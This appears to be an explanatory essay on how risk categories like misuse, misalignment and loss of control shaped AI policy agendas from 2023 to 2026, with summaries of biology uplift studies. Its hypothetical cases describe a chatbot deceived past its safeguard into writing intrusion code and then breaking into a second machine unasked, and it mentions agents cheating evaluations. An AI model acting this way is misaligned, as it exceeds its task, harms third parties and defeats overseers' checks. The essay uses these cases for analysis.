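# How choices of risk category shaped government and laboratory agendas on AI

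## Risk categories, agendas and the events of 2023 to 2026

In AI policy, a risk category is a named class of danger, such as cyber misuse or loss of control, that an institution uses to divide up its work. Governments and AI developers began to rely heavily on these categories in 2023, in the months after OpenAI's ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public. Since then they have founded institutes, passed laws, designed tests and hired teams, and each time they have had to decide which dangers to group together and which to leave to others.

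Published schemes group AI risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last meaning dangers that arise as wide use of AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. (European law instead uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has five headings: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. After reviewing more than a dozen schemes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) judged that overviews of catastrophic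 risk choose and group dangers in a "fairly subjective" way.

### One break-in, filed four ways

Suppose a man with little hacking skill wants a company's customer records. He tells a chatbot that he is a security consultant with permission to test the company's network. The chatbot finds a server running software two years out of date and writes the code that gets him in. Then, without his asking, it uses a password it finds there to log in to a second machine. He copies the records and sells them.

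An official who classifies this case as misuse focuses on the man, who lied and stole with the chatbot as his tool. On this view, the police should find him, and the developer should close his account and make it harder for others to do the same. Chin's measures against deliberate harm fit this reading: identity checks on customers, detection of malicious use, tighter security around the model, and controls like those governments place on other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Bengio and colleagues also classify cyberattacks as malicious use.

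Classifying the incident as misalignment shifts attention to the second machine, which the chatbot opened without being asked, even though its developer had trained it not to break into things. The developer's own researchers then need to find out why the training failed and whether the model would do the same for an honest customer, and catching the thief would not help them much.

A product-safety lawyer would see a defect, because the developer sold a chatbot with a safeguard against this kind of request and a thin cover story defeated it. The remedy would be a repair and perhaps compensation, which the company that lost its records would seek through a regulator or a court. The head of a national cybersecurity agency might hardly mention AI. She would focus on the server, which nobody had updated for two years and which a competent intruder could have entered anyway, and would say that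 the network's owner and the software's supplier need to act.

All four descriptions of the break-in are true, but each identifies a different cause, so the response comes out of a different budget and requires different evidence. Someone worried about misuse wants to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available tools. The usual method is to give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. Someone worried about misalignment has to watch what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. An institute that ran only uplift studies, however well, could miss the second machine.

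This is why specialists in risk management pay so much attention to the start of the process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. According to the paper, planning determines which impacts get emphasis, who takes part, how people measure success and how much risk they accept. This is plausible as a claim about procedure inside an organisation, but it is much harder to tell whether a risk category can change a national budget in the same way.

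### The main terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the most capable level of its time. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh set no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. They also include agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) and robots built on such models.

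Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a conflict with the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, a community or society. It matters whose intentions count, because the chatbot that wrote the intrusion code did what its user wanted and what its developer had tried to prevent. The UK government has also distinguished between the two sources of harm. In a statement of 24 February 2025, carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them.

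Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but doesn't always. For example, a chatbot that opens a second machine but stops when told to is misaligned and still under control. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. The two would need different monitoring, because a gradual loss may involve no single event to report.

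CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which security officials treat as one category. The grouping predates the current concern with AI. In AI policy, the term nearly always refers to misuse, in which a person with harmful intentions gets help from a capable model.

Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud or false information. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. Chin gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. He counts existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

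"Present harms" refers to time and "catastrophic risk" to size, though people often treat them as two ends of one scale. Cyberattack can fall under both. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place misuse and crime among the areas where AI has already done real harm to a considerable extent, while Chin includes cyber offence in his list of catastrophic risks. Both can be right, but the total spent on "catastrophic" risk will depend on whether cyber is included.

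### The institutions

Three public bodies and four companies appear throughout the story.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests frontier models. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to eWeek, its original aim was to explore "all the risks", including social harms.

Its US counterpart is a small division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, including new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft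 and xAI reported in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and is the only one of the three with legal powers over developers. Chin lists the four systemic risks in the accompanying code of practice as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

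OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) it let anyone download. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a developer will manage risk as its models improve. They often use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the areas of consensus as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

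### How to observe an agenda

An agenda is the set of problems to which an institution devotes money, staff, tests or rules at a given time. Names and speeches are poor evidence of an agenda. For example, the UK institute's new name doesn't show whether its agenda changed. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee's chair that the name "better reflects" the institute's focus, whereas eWeek saw a significant departure from the original mandate.

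On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a purer case because the term changed but the technology it covers did not. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the episode to remarks of July 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, and that several agencies still use both terms.

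Better evidence comes from five kinds of record, each with its own weakness.

Budgets are the most direct evidence of which risks an institution prioritised, but few institutions publish how much of their total went to each risk, such as biology or fraud.

Staffing is often more revealing, because a team usually works on a specific subject. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name in February 2025, also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. This assigned staff to a named risk category. A new team can still consist of existing staff under a new name, so it helps to know who did the work before.

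Tests show which dangers their designers thought worth looking for. On its mission page, NIST says the US centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre's research blog also carries a piece on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is arguably closer to misalignment than to any of those three. A centre's actual work can differ from its stated categories, and only the list of its tests would show the difference.

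Laws last longest and bind people outside the institution that makes them, but they take a long time to pass. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so parts of it reflect an earlier view of the dangers.

Paper counts are easy to misread. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the US centre as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Someone counting its papers might conclude that it had lost interest in a risk when it had only stopped discussing it publicly. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft advice for measuring uplift.

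A single record is weak evidence that an agenda shifted, but several records changing together are fairly strong evidence. The order of the changes also matters, because a risk category cannot have led to the creation of a team that already existed.

### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
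- 30 May 2023: Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as notes to the U.S. Code record.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches its AI Safety Institute.
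- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- 14 February 2025: The UK government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The U.S. Department of Commerce turns the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
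- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish their second report, without the bias, privacy, environmental and copyright issues that the first had covered.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

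### The question and its three answers

Between 2023 and 2026, some AI risks got institutes, tests and laws, while others got much less. How much of this difference was due to the choice of risk categories, and how much of the money and staff would have gone to the same places whatever categories were used?

One explanation is framing, which means describing a situation in a way that emphasises some causes, victims and remedies over others. On this view, once officials spoke of AI as a security matter, defence and intelligence bodies became the obvious ones to handle it, and discrimination began to seem like a problem for others to address. Political scientists have long made similar arguments about other fields in their work on problem definition, the process by which people come to see a condition as a public problem with a cause and a responsible party.

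A second answer is that institutions responded to the risks themselves. Cyber misuse got attention because models became good at hacking. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-linked groups already use such systems in attacks. If this is right, the categories are mostly labels for risks that people found evidence of, and institutions that started with different labels should have ended up working on much the same problems.

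The remaining answer concerns interests and institutions. A security ministry tends to find security problems, and a developer may well prefer a risk category in which customers cause the harm to one in which its product does. Organisational position could matter too, since staff at the US centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Trump's order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. One would expect such a change if developers had influence, but it is much weaker evidence about which risks the policy covered than about how strict it was.

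These answers can all be partly true of the same decision. A ministry may take up a danger both because it is real and because the ministry likes the label. Telling the answers apart requires cases where they lead to different predictions: a label that changed while the danger stayed the same, a danger that grew before anyone had named it, or a category whose first champions already had the staff to work on it.

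## The view that framing sets priorities

The argument that framing sets priorities starts from the difference between a condition and a problem. Old computers in hospitals are a condition, and people may put up with them for decades. They become a problem once enough people believe that someone should do something about them. John Kingdon built *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) around this difference, after nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. If he was right, facts about a danger are rarely enough to make a government act. Somebody also has to describe the danger as a public matter, and the description may well affect who gets funding.

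In a 1993 article, David Rochefort and Roger Cobb found that problem definition occurs at every stage of policy-making, from raising an issue to passing a law. They said scholars had written little about it and shared no framework, so they proposed one. Their framework covers a problem's cause, its severity, how many people it affects, how new it is, how personally relevant it is, who the victims are, and whether anyone has an affordable solution. For AI, this suggests that a severe and novel danger will get higher priority than a common one. For example, an engineered pandemic would have an advantage over invoice fraud even in a year when only fraud caused harm.

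### Stone's causal stories

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people who want the government to act tell a story in which somebody's conduct produced the harm, while their opponents blame nature or bad luck. She sorted these stories by whether anyone guided the action towards a purpose and whether anyone intended the result. The grid below shows her four types, with examples from a textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*.

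| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: cigarette makers kept selling after they had evidence of harm | Inadvertent cause: a US law meant to close gaps in school achievement pushed art and music aside |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: officials carry out someone else's policy to the letter | Accidental cause: hurricanes, fires, some illness |

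The boundaries between the types are unclear. The textbook classes Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 under mechanical causes, because officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. But nobody designed the system to be slow, so "accident" seems the better fit. If anything, this ambiguity helps Stone's case, because opponents can argue for whichever type suits them.

Stone argued that once people accept a causal story, they know whom to blame and whom to trust to fix the problem, and previously unconnected victims may become allies. *One Health in the public mind*, on how people explain diseases that jump from animals to humans, similarly divides such accounts into a causal story of villains and victims and a preferred way forward made up of heroes and solutions.

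In one hypothetical case, a criminal gang rents an AI agent and tells it to lock a billing company's files until the company pays. The agent finds a forgotten connection from the company's network to a hospital and locks the patient records too. The damage spreads quickly because the hospital's managers had put off replacing old computers so they could hire nurses, and surgeons cancel operations for nine days. All four of Stone's types fit this case.

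| Causal story | Culprit | Remedy | Responsible agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional: the gang attacked for money and did not care who suffered | The gang | Arrests, sanctions, bans from AI services | Police and intelligence services |
| Mechanical: the agent did what its makers built it to do, which was to get past obstacles | The developer | Tests before release, limits on what agents may do, legal liability | An AI regulator or testing institute |
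| Inadvertent: managers chose nurses over computers and did not foresee the result | The managers, and whoever set their budget | Security standards and money for new equipment | The health ministry |
| Accidental: a connection that nobody knew about happened to lead to a hospital | Nobody | Backups, paper procedures, a fund for victims | Emergency planners |

A government could do all of this, but it probably wouldn't fund all of it equally. Suppose the interior minister appears on television first and talks about cyber criminals. The police get a new unit, which reports its arrests the following year, and the hospital still has its old computers. Stone's theory implies that if the health minister had spoken first, and people had accepted her account, the same facts would have led to a different budget.

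The agent is hard to place in Stone's grid. Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, along with the weather, because there is no culprit. A safety researcher who describes the agent's detour as misalignment wants people to conclude that the developer trained it carelessly, which would make the cause inadvertent. On Stone's theory, then, misalignment should attract little regulation until somebody persuades officials to think of it as negligence. Misuse doesn't face this obstacle, because every case involves someone who intended harm.

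Stone thought a story was more likely to succeed if prominent people told it, if it fit widely held values, and if its remedy left wealth and power roughly where they were. With the last condition, she conceded a good deal to the view that interests set priorities.

### Owners, windows and venues

Stone's essay doesn't explain why some people's stories count for more than others'. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield had an answer in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), his study of drink-driving in the United States. He asked why officials blamed road deaths on drunk drivers when they could also have looked at the design of cars or the lack of other ways home from a bar. He argued that certain groups own a problem, in the sense that others accept their authority to define it. He also separated the question of what causes a problem from that of who has to fix it.

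For AI, Gusfield's account predicts that a risk will become a priority if it resembles a problem that a powerful body already owns. By 2023, weapons specialists in government had long owned chemical and biological threats, so a warning about AI and pathogens clearly belonged with them. No department owned the problem of loss of control, so outside researchers had a chance to become its owners.

Kingdon's mechanism depends more on timing. He described three separate streams: problems that people worry about, policies that specialists have worked out in advance, and politics (elections, the public mood and changes of personnel). Occasionally a window opens, and an advocate, or "policy entrepreneur", joins an existing policy to a problem that has just caught attention. His theory implies that AI risks had an advantage if specialists already had a proposal for them when ChatGPT made ministers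 interested in AI. A serious risk could miss the window if no one had worked out a remedy.

*Raising complex public health challenges on local government agendas*, a Norwegian case study, shows on a small scale how new participants joined after an issue was described differently. The issue was young people who were not in work, education or training. Once people in local government described them as a demographic and workforce challenge, local businesses got involved, and the issue moved from low politics to high politics. The researchers thought the new description was crucial, though a single case can't show what would have happened without it.

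In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones linked a policy's image, meaning how people understand it and feel about it, to its venue, the body that has authority over it. A small circle of agencies, firms and committees, which political scientists call a policy subsystem, can run a policy quietly for years while its image stays favourable. The book's best-known case is American nuclear power. As its image changed from progress to danger, critics found ways to challenge it through the courts, the states and new regulatory bodies, and the subsystem lost control.

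Baumgartner and Jones had already named this "subsystem collapse" in 1991 and linked changes of venue to dramatic reversals of policy; the blog post *Subsystem collapse* reproduces the passage. *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, on Baumgartner's university website, sets out the wider theory that the same institutions produce many small adjustments and a fair number of radical departures. If the theory holds for AI, priorities should move in jumps, each accompanied by a new image and a new venue. Moving AI from a science ministry to an interior ministry could also change priorities even if the technology stayed the same.

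### Frame conflicts and security threats

Donald Schön and Martin Rein doubted that better evidence would settle which description is right. In *Frame Reflection* (1994), they distinguished policy disagreements, which people can resolve by examining the facts, from policy controversies, in which each side's frame determines which facts it counts. In an example from Schön's earlier work on housing, planners who saw a slum as a blight wanted to clear it, while those who saw it as a natural community wanted to protect it. A survey of the buildings would have done little to change either group's mind.

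If framing sets priorities, a new AI test result should change few minds about which risks matter most. Suppose a test finds that a model does not help novices make a pathogen. Someone who worries about catastrophe will note that the next model may help them, and someone who worries about discrimination will question whether the test was worth funding.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts on AI that propose very different remedies. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, calls for strict international limits. A manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen calls for freedom from regulation. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on harms to marginalised communities, supports the right of communities to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such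 narratives narrow the options that governments consider. Their evidence is one text from each camp, which is enough to show that the frames differ but provides very little information about what governments did with them.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School describe how an issue becomes securitized. A speaker presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value and calls for measures outside the normal rules, and an audience accepts. Without that acceptance, there is only a "securitizing move". The theory predicts that securitizing an AI risk will bring secrecy, speed and a larger role for intelligence agencies. Harms that threaten nobody's survival, such as unfair hiring, should lose attention.

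The May 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war was close to a textbook securitizing move. Much of what followed was ordinary policy, including voluntary testing agreements and legislation that took years. By the Copenhagen School's strict test, governments accepted the move only in part. Critics of AI policy often use "securitization" more loosely, for any shift of work to security departments. That claim is easier to support, but the theory's predictions about emergency measures don't apply to it.

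### State legislators and Germany's AI debate

Most of these theories came from work on older subjects such as road safety and nuclear power, and a few researchers have since applied them to AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, before AI had a settled place in party politics. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, of whom only 129 (about 2%) responded. The respondents came from 44 states, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

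Members of both parties worried about AI in general. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that called social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed when the questions touched on an old political dispute. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 18% of Republicans, but on self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%. This roughly fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, since people apply the images they already have of the police and the military to those institutions' uses of AI.

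Jacobson and colleagues also traced four cases of enacted legislation through hearings, amendments and votes. The clearest is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such tools could introduce racial bias. An opposing representative denied there was any bias, and a defence lawyer said cash bail was the real injustice. The bill's sponsor and his allies then began to stress transparency, saying nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias but kept public access to the documents. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

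The bill's stated problem changed before the vote, as the framing view requires, but its contents changed at the same time. Legislators who disliked the duty to prove a tool unbiased no longer had to vote for it, and they may have cared more about the lighter duty than about the new description. One of the bill's main promoters was also the director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release defendants without it. His industry's interest helps explain why the bill existed, while framing explains, at most, why it ended up being about openness.

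In 2021 the Colorado legislature considered a bill on insurers' use of AI, and the debate centred on racial discrimination. Insurance associations opposed civil rights and consumer groups, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022 a bill restricted the use of facial recognition by the police and in schools. Discrimination was now one of several concerns, six academics supported the bill, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for it.

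Jacobson and colleagues describe advocates as "subsystem shopping" when they attach a new issue to whichever established policy field has the most favorable politics. In the facial recognition debate, schools made the issue less purely about crime. But the two Colorado bills also differed in their witnesses and the businesses they affected, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of framing. Because the study covers only bills that became law, it also can't show how often advocates reframed an issue and still lost.

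Evidence for the framing view is more mixed in Germany. Three political scientists compared what people said about AI in 281 newspaper articles, 356 speeches in the federal parliament and 818 comments from a government consultation. The material covered November 2017 to November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its national AI strategy. The researchers coded 1,035 statements by the policy issue raised and the kind of instrument the speaker wanted, such as regulation or investment.

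Technology, commerce and education were prominent issues in all three venues, but the policy measures favoured in each varied much more. Newspapers carried many calls for regulation and for action by companies and other private bodies, while members of parliament talked mostly about investment, information and education. Over the two years the newspaper and parliamentary debates grew more alike, mainly because regulation became more important in both.

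If a simple version of the framing view were right, people who agree on the problem would come to agree on the remedy, but in Germany they mostly hadn't. The coding may partly explain this, because "technology" is such a broad category that two speakers could both fall under it while giving opposite accounts of the cause. The timing also fits the view poorly. The rise of regulation followed the adoption of the national strategy, and the researchers think the strategy probably caused it, so here a government decision seems to have shaped the debate.

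The risks listed in official documents may also reflect selection. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published. The committees gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and the risks they listed only partly matched a taxonomy drawn from the research literature. Researchers tended to stress how a system and its social setting produce harm together, while the committees treated risks one by one. This suggests that officials do not simply copy the experts' list. It doesn't show that the committees chose badly, since researchers also frame risks in their own way.

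### The argument and its weakest premise

With the theories combined, the argument runs as follows.

1. An institution has too little money, staff and attention to act on every danger.
2. The facts about a danger usually fit more than one account of its cause.
3. Each account implies a different culprit, remedy and responsible body.
4. Officials often adopt one account before they have compared the alternatives, and they assign the work accordingly.
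5. A body that has received staff and tests for one category of danger goes on looking for that category.
6. So a different choice of category would have produced a different agenda, even with the same risks and the same interests.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the hospital case shows that the second and third are at least sometimes true. The fifth is plausible, though a believer in institutional interests would say the same thing. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which requires that the account came first and that it affected who got the work. The Idaho case supports this only in part. According to Nowlin (2011), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, policy scholars grew dissatisfied with an older model that divided policy-making into stages, and one major criticism was that it contained no causal mechanism. A theory of framing would also lack one if it claimed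 only that frames "matter".

The main objection to this view is that people in government often decide what they want first and choose the description afterwards. A minister who wants to keep a testing body and also please AI companies might describe the body's work as security, and the frame would then follow from a decision already made. Kingdon's theory partly supports this objection, because the policy entrepreneurs he describes promote a solution for years and attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

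Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, offers a partial reply. In her account, a problem definition can come before policy-making, form part of it, or result from it. She studied how US officials came to define the paperwork that the government demands from the public as a burden to reduce. In 1980 Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act and created an office to review agencies' requests for information. The following year President Ronald Reagan gave that office the much larger task of reviewing major federal regulations. Even if some supporters had wanted less regulation from the start and saw paperwork as a convenient complaint, defining it as a burden led to an office with staff and legal powers that a later president could use.

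A frame that somebody chose as an excuse for one decision can still shape the next. This supports the claim that risk categories make agendas last and limit later choices, but not the claim that they started the process. Showing that a category started an AI agenda would require documents that used the category before the decision, while other options were still open. To test whether the category made the agenda last, researchers would look at what happened to staff and tests after the original reason had weakened.

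### Observations that would count against the view

Anyone testing the view that framing sets priorities has to identify the frame from speeches or drafts before looking at the budget. Otherwise, they can protect the view by describing any outcome as a victory for some frame.

*Measles, Media and Memory* comes close to such a test, and its findings count against the view that framing sets priorities. It applies Stone's types to decades of newspaper coverage. After the vaccine arrived, journalists at first presented measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut programmes without foreseeing the result. Most recently they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed false information. Stone associated inadvertent causes with liberal explanations and intentional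 causes with conservative ones, so the coverage moved in a conservative direction. Vaccination policy moved the other way, towards a larger federal role and wider local powers to require vaccination. Newspaper stories are not the same as the accounts that officials use among themselves, but if framing strongly shaped policy, coverage and policy should have moved in the same direction.

A similar split in AI policy would weaken this view. If ministers spoke mainly about extinction while their departments spent mainly on countering fraud and cyberattacks, the public frame would have done little to set the agenda. The view would also be weaker if money and staff moved towards a danger before anyone in government had adopted the category for it.

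The renamed safety institutes offer another test of this view. If they have kept the same teams, tests and budgets, the change of category can't have mattered much. Survey experiments on risk narratives address the narrower question of whether hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

The view that framing sets priorities would be hardest to defend if governments that categorized AI differently ended up with the same agenda. Suppose that one government treated AI as a matter of national security, another as consumer protection and a third as industrial policy, and that five years later all three were running the same tests for the same dangers with similar shares of their budgets. Each would have started with a different idea of who was to blame, who should be in charge and where the issue should be handled, but these differences would have had no lasting effect.

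## The view that priorities followed the risks themselves

If governments with different risk categories ended up running the same tests, the likeliest reason would be that the dangers were real and hard to miss. On this view, officials and developers concentrated on biological and cyber misuse because a successful attack could do enormous damage and AI models were quickly getting better at the skills an attacker needs.

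Much of the case for worrying about biology existed before anyone had tested a chatbot. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gave two reasons for its particular concern about biology. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The first was that a virus can spread far beyond where it is released, unlike weapons with more local effects. The second was that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect everyone. Mouton, Lucas and Guest noted in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) that a university laboratory might recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion to develop.

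Few people disputed that a pandemic would be terrible. They didn't know how much uplift a chatbot would give an attacker.

### The first uplift studies

Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked researchers to play attackers planning an attack. They gave each of four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company, to three teams of three people. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had an LLM from summer 2023. Three extra teams with different backgrounds brought the total to 15. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

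Experts in biology and security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) on two measures, which the researchers combined as a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan with perfect biology (9) and hopeless logistics (1) would score √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would be 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without an LLM. However, only four teams worked without one, and Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on each team probably mattered much more than the LLM did.

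OpenAI ran a larger study with GPT-4, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students completed five written tasks covering the stages from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects.

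Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both studies had too many limitations to be conclusive. The same year, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic found no uplift from its Claude model, but even the people without the model did surprisingly well.

These results gave officials a reason to keep watching biology but much less reason to rank it first. For this period, anyone who thinks the risk itself set the priority therefore has to rely on how bad an attack would be and where the technology seemed to be going.

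### Stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

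Before the release, Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), people with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model's score by the internet-only score, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It had judged that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

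Opus 4 fell below Anthropic's own threshold, and every participant in the test made critical errors in the plan. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to rule out the danger. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had already decided to introduce stronger protections for its next top model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. One reason was to get practice before the protections became essential. The test results still made some difference, since Sonnet 4 didn't get the same safeguards.

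OpenAI reasoned in much the same way. In June 2025 it argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It argued that several small improvements, none of them alarming alone, could together take a model over the threshold. Outside experts who tried the agent thought that a beginner would still need laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

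### Laboratory work and computer work

The largest public test of those laboratory skills took place that same summer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to LLMs as well as the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

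Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with LLMs and 55.3% without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

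So few people finished that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, LLMs might have slightly reduced the chance of success, but they probably didn't triple it. People with LLMs also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

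Novices gained much more when they could do the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the hardest. With LLMs, they were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices probably didn't get all they could from the models.

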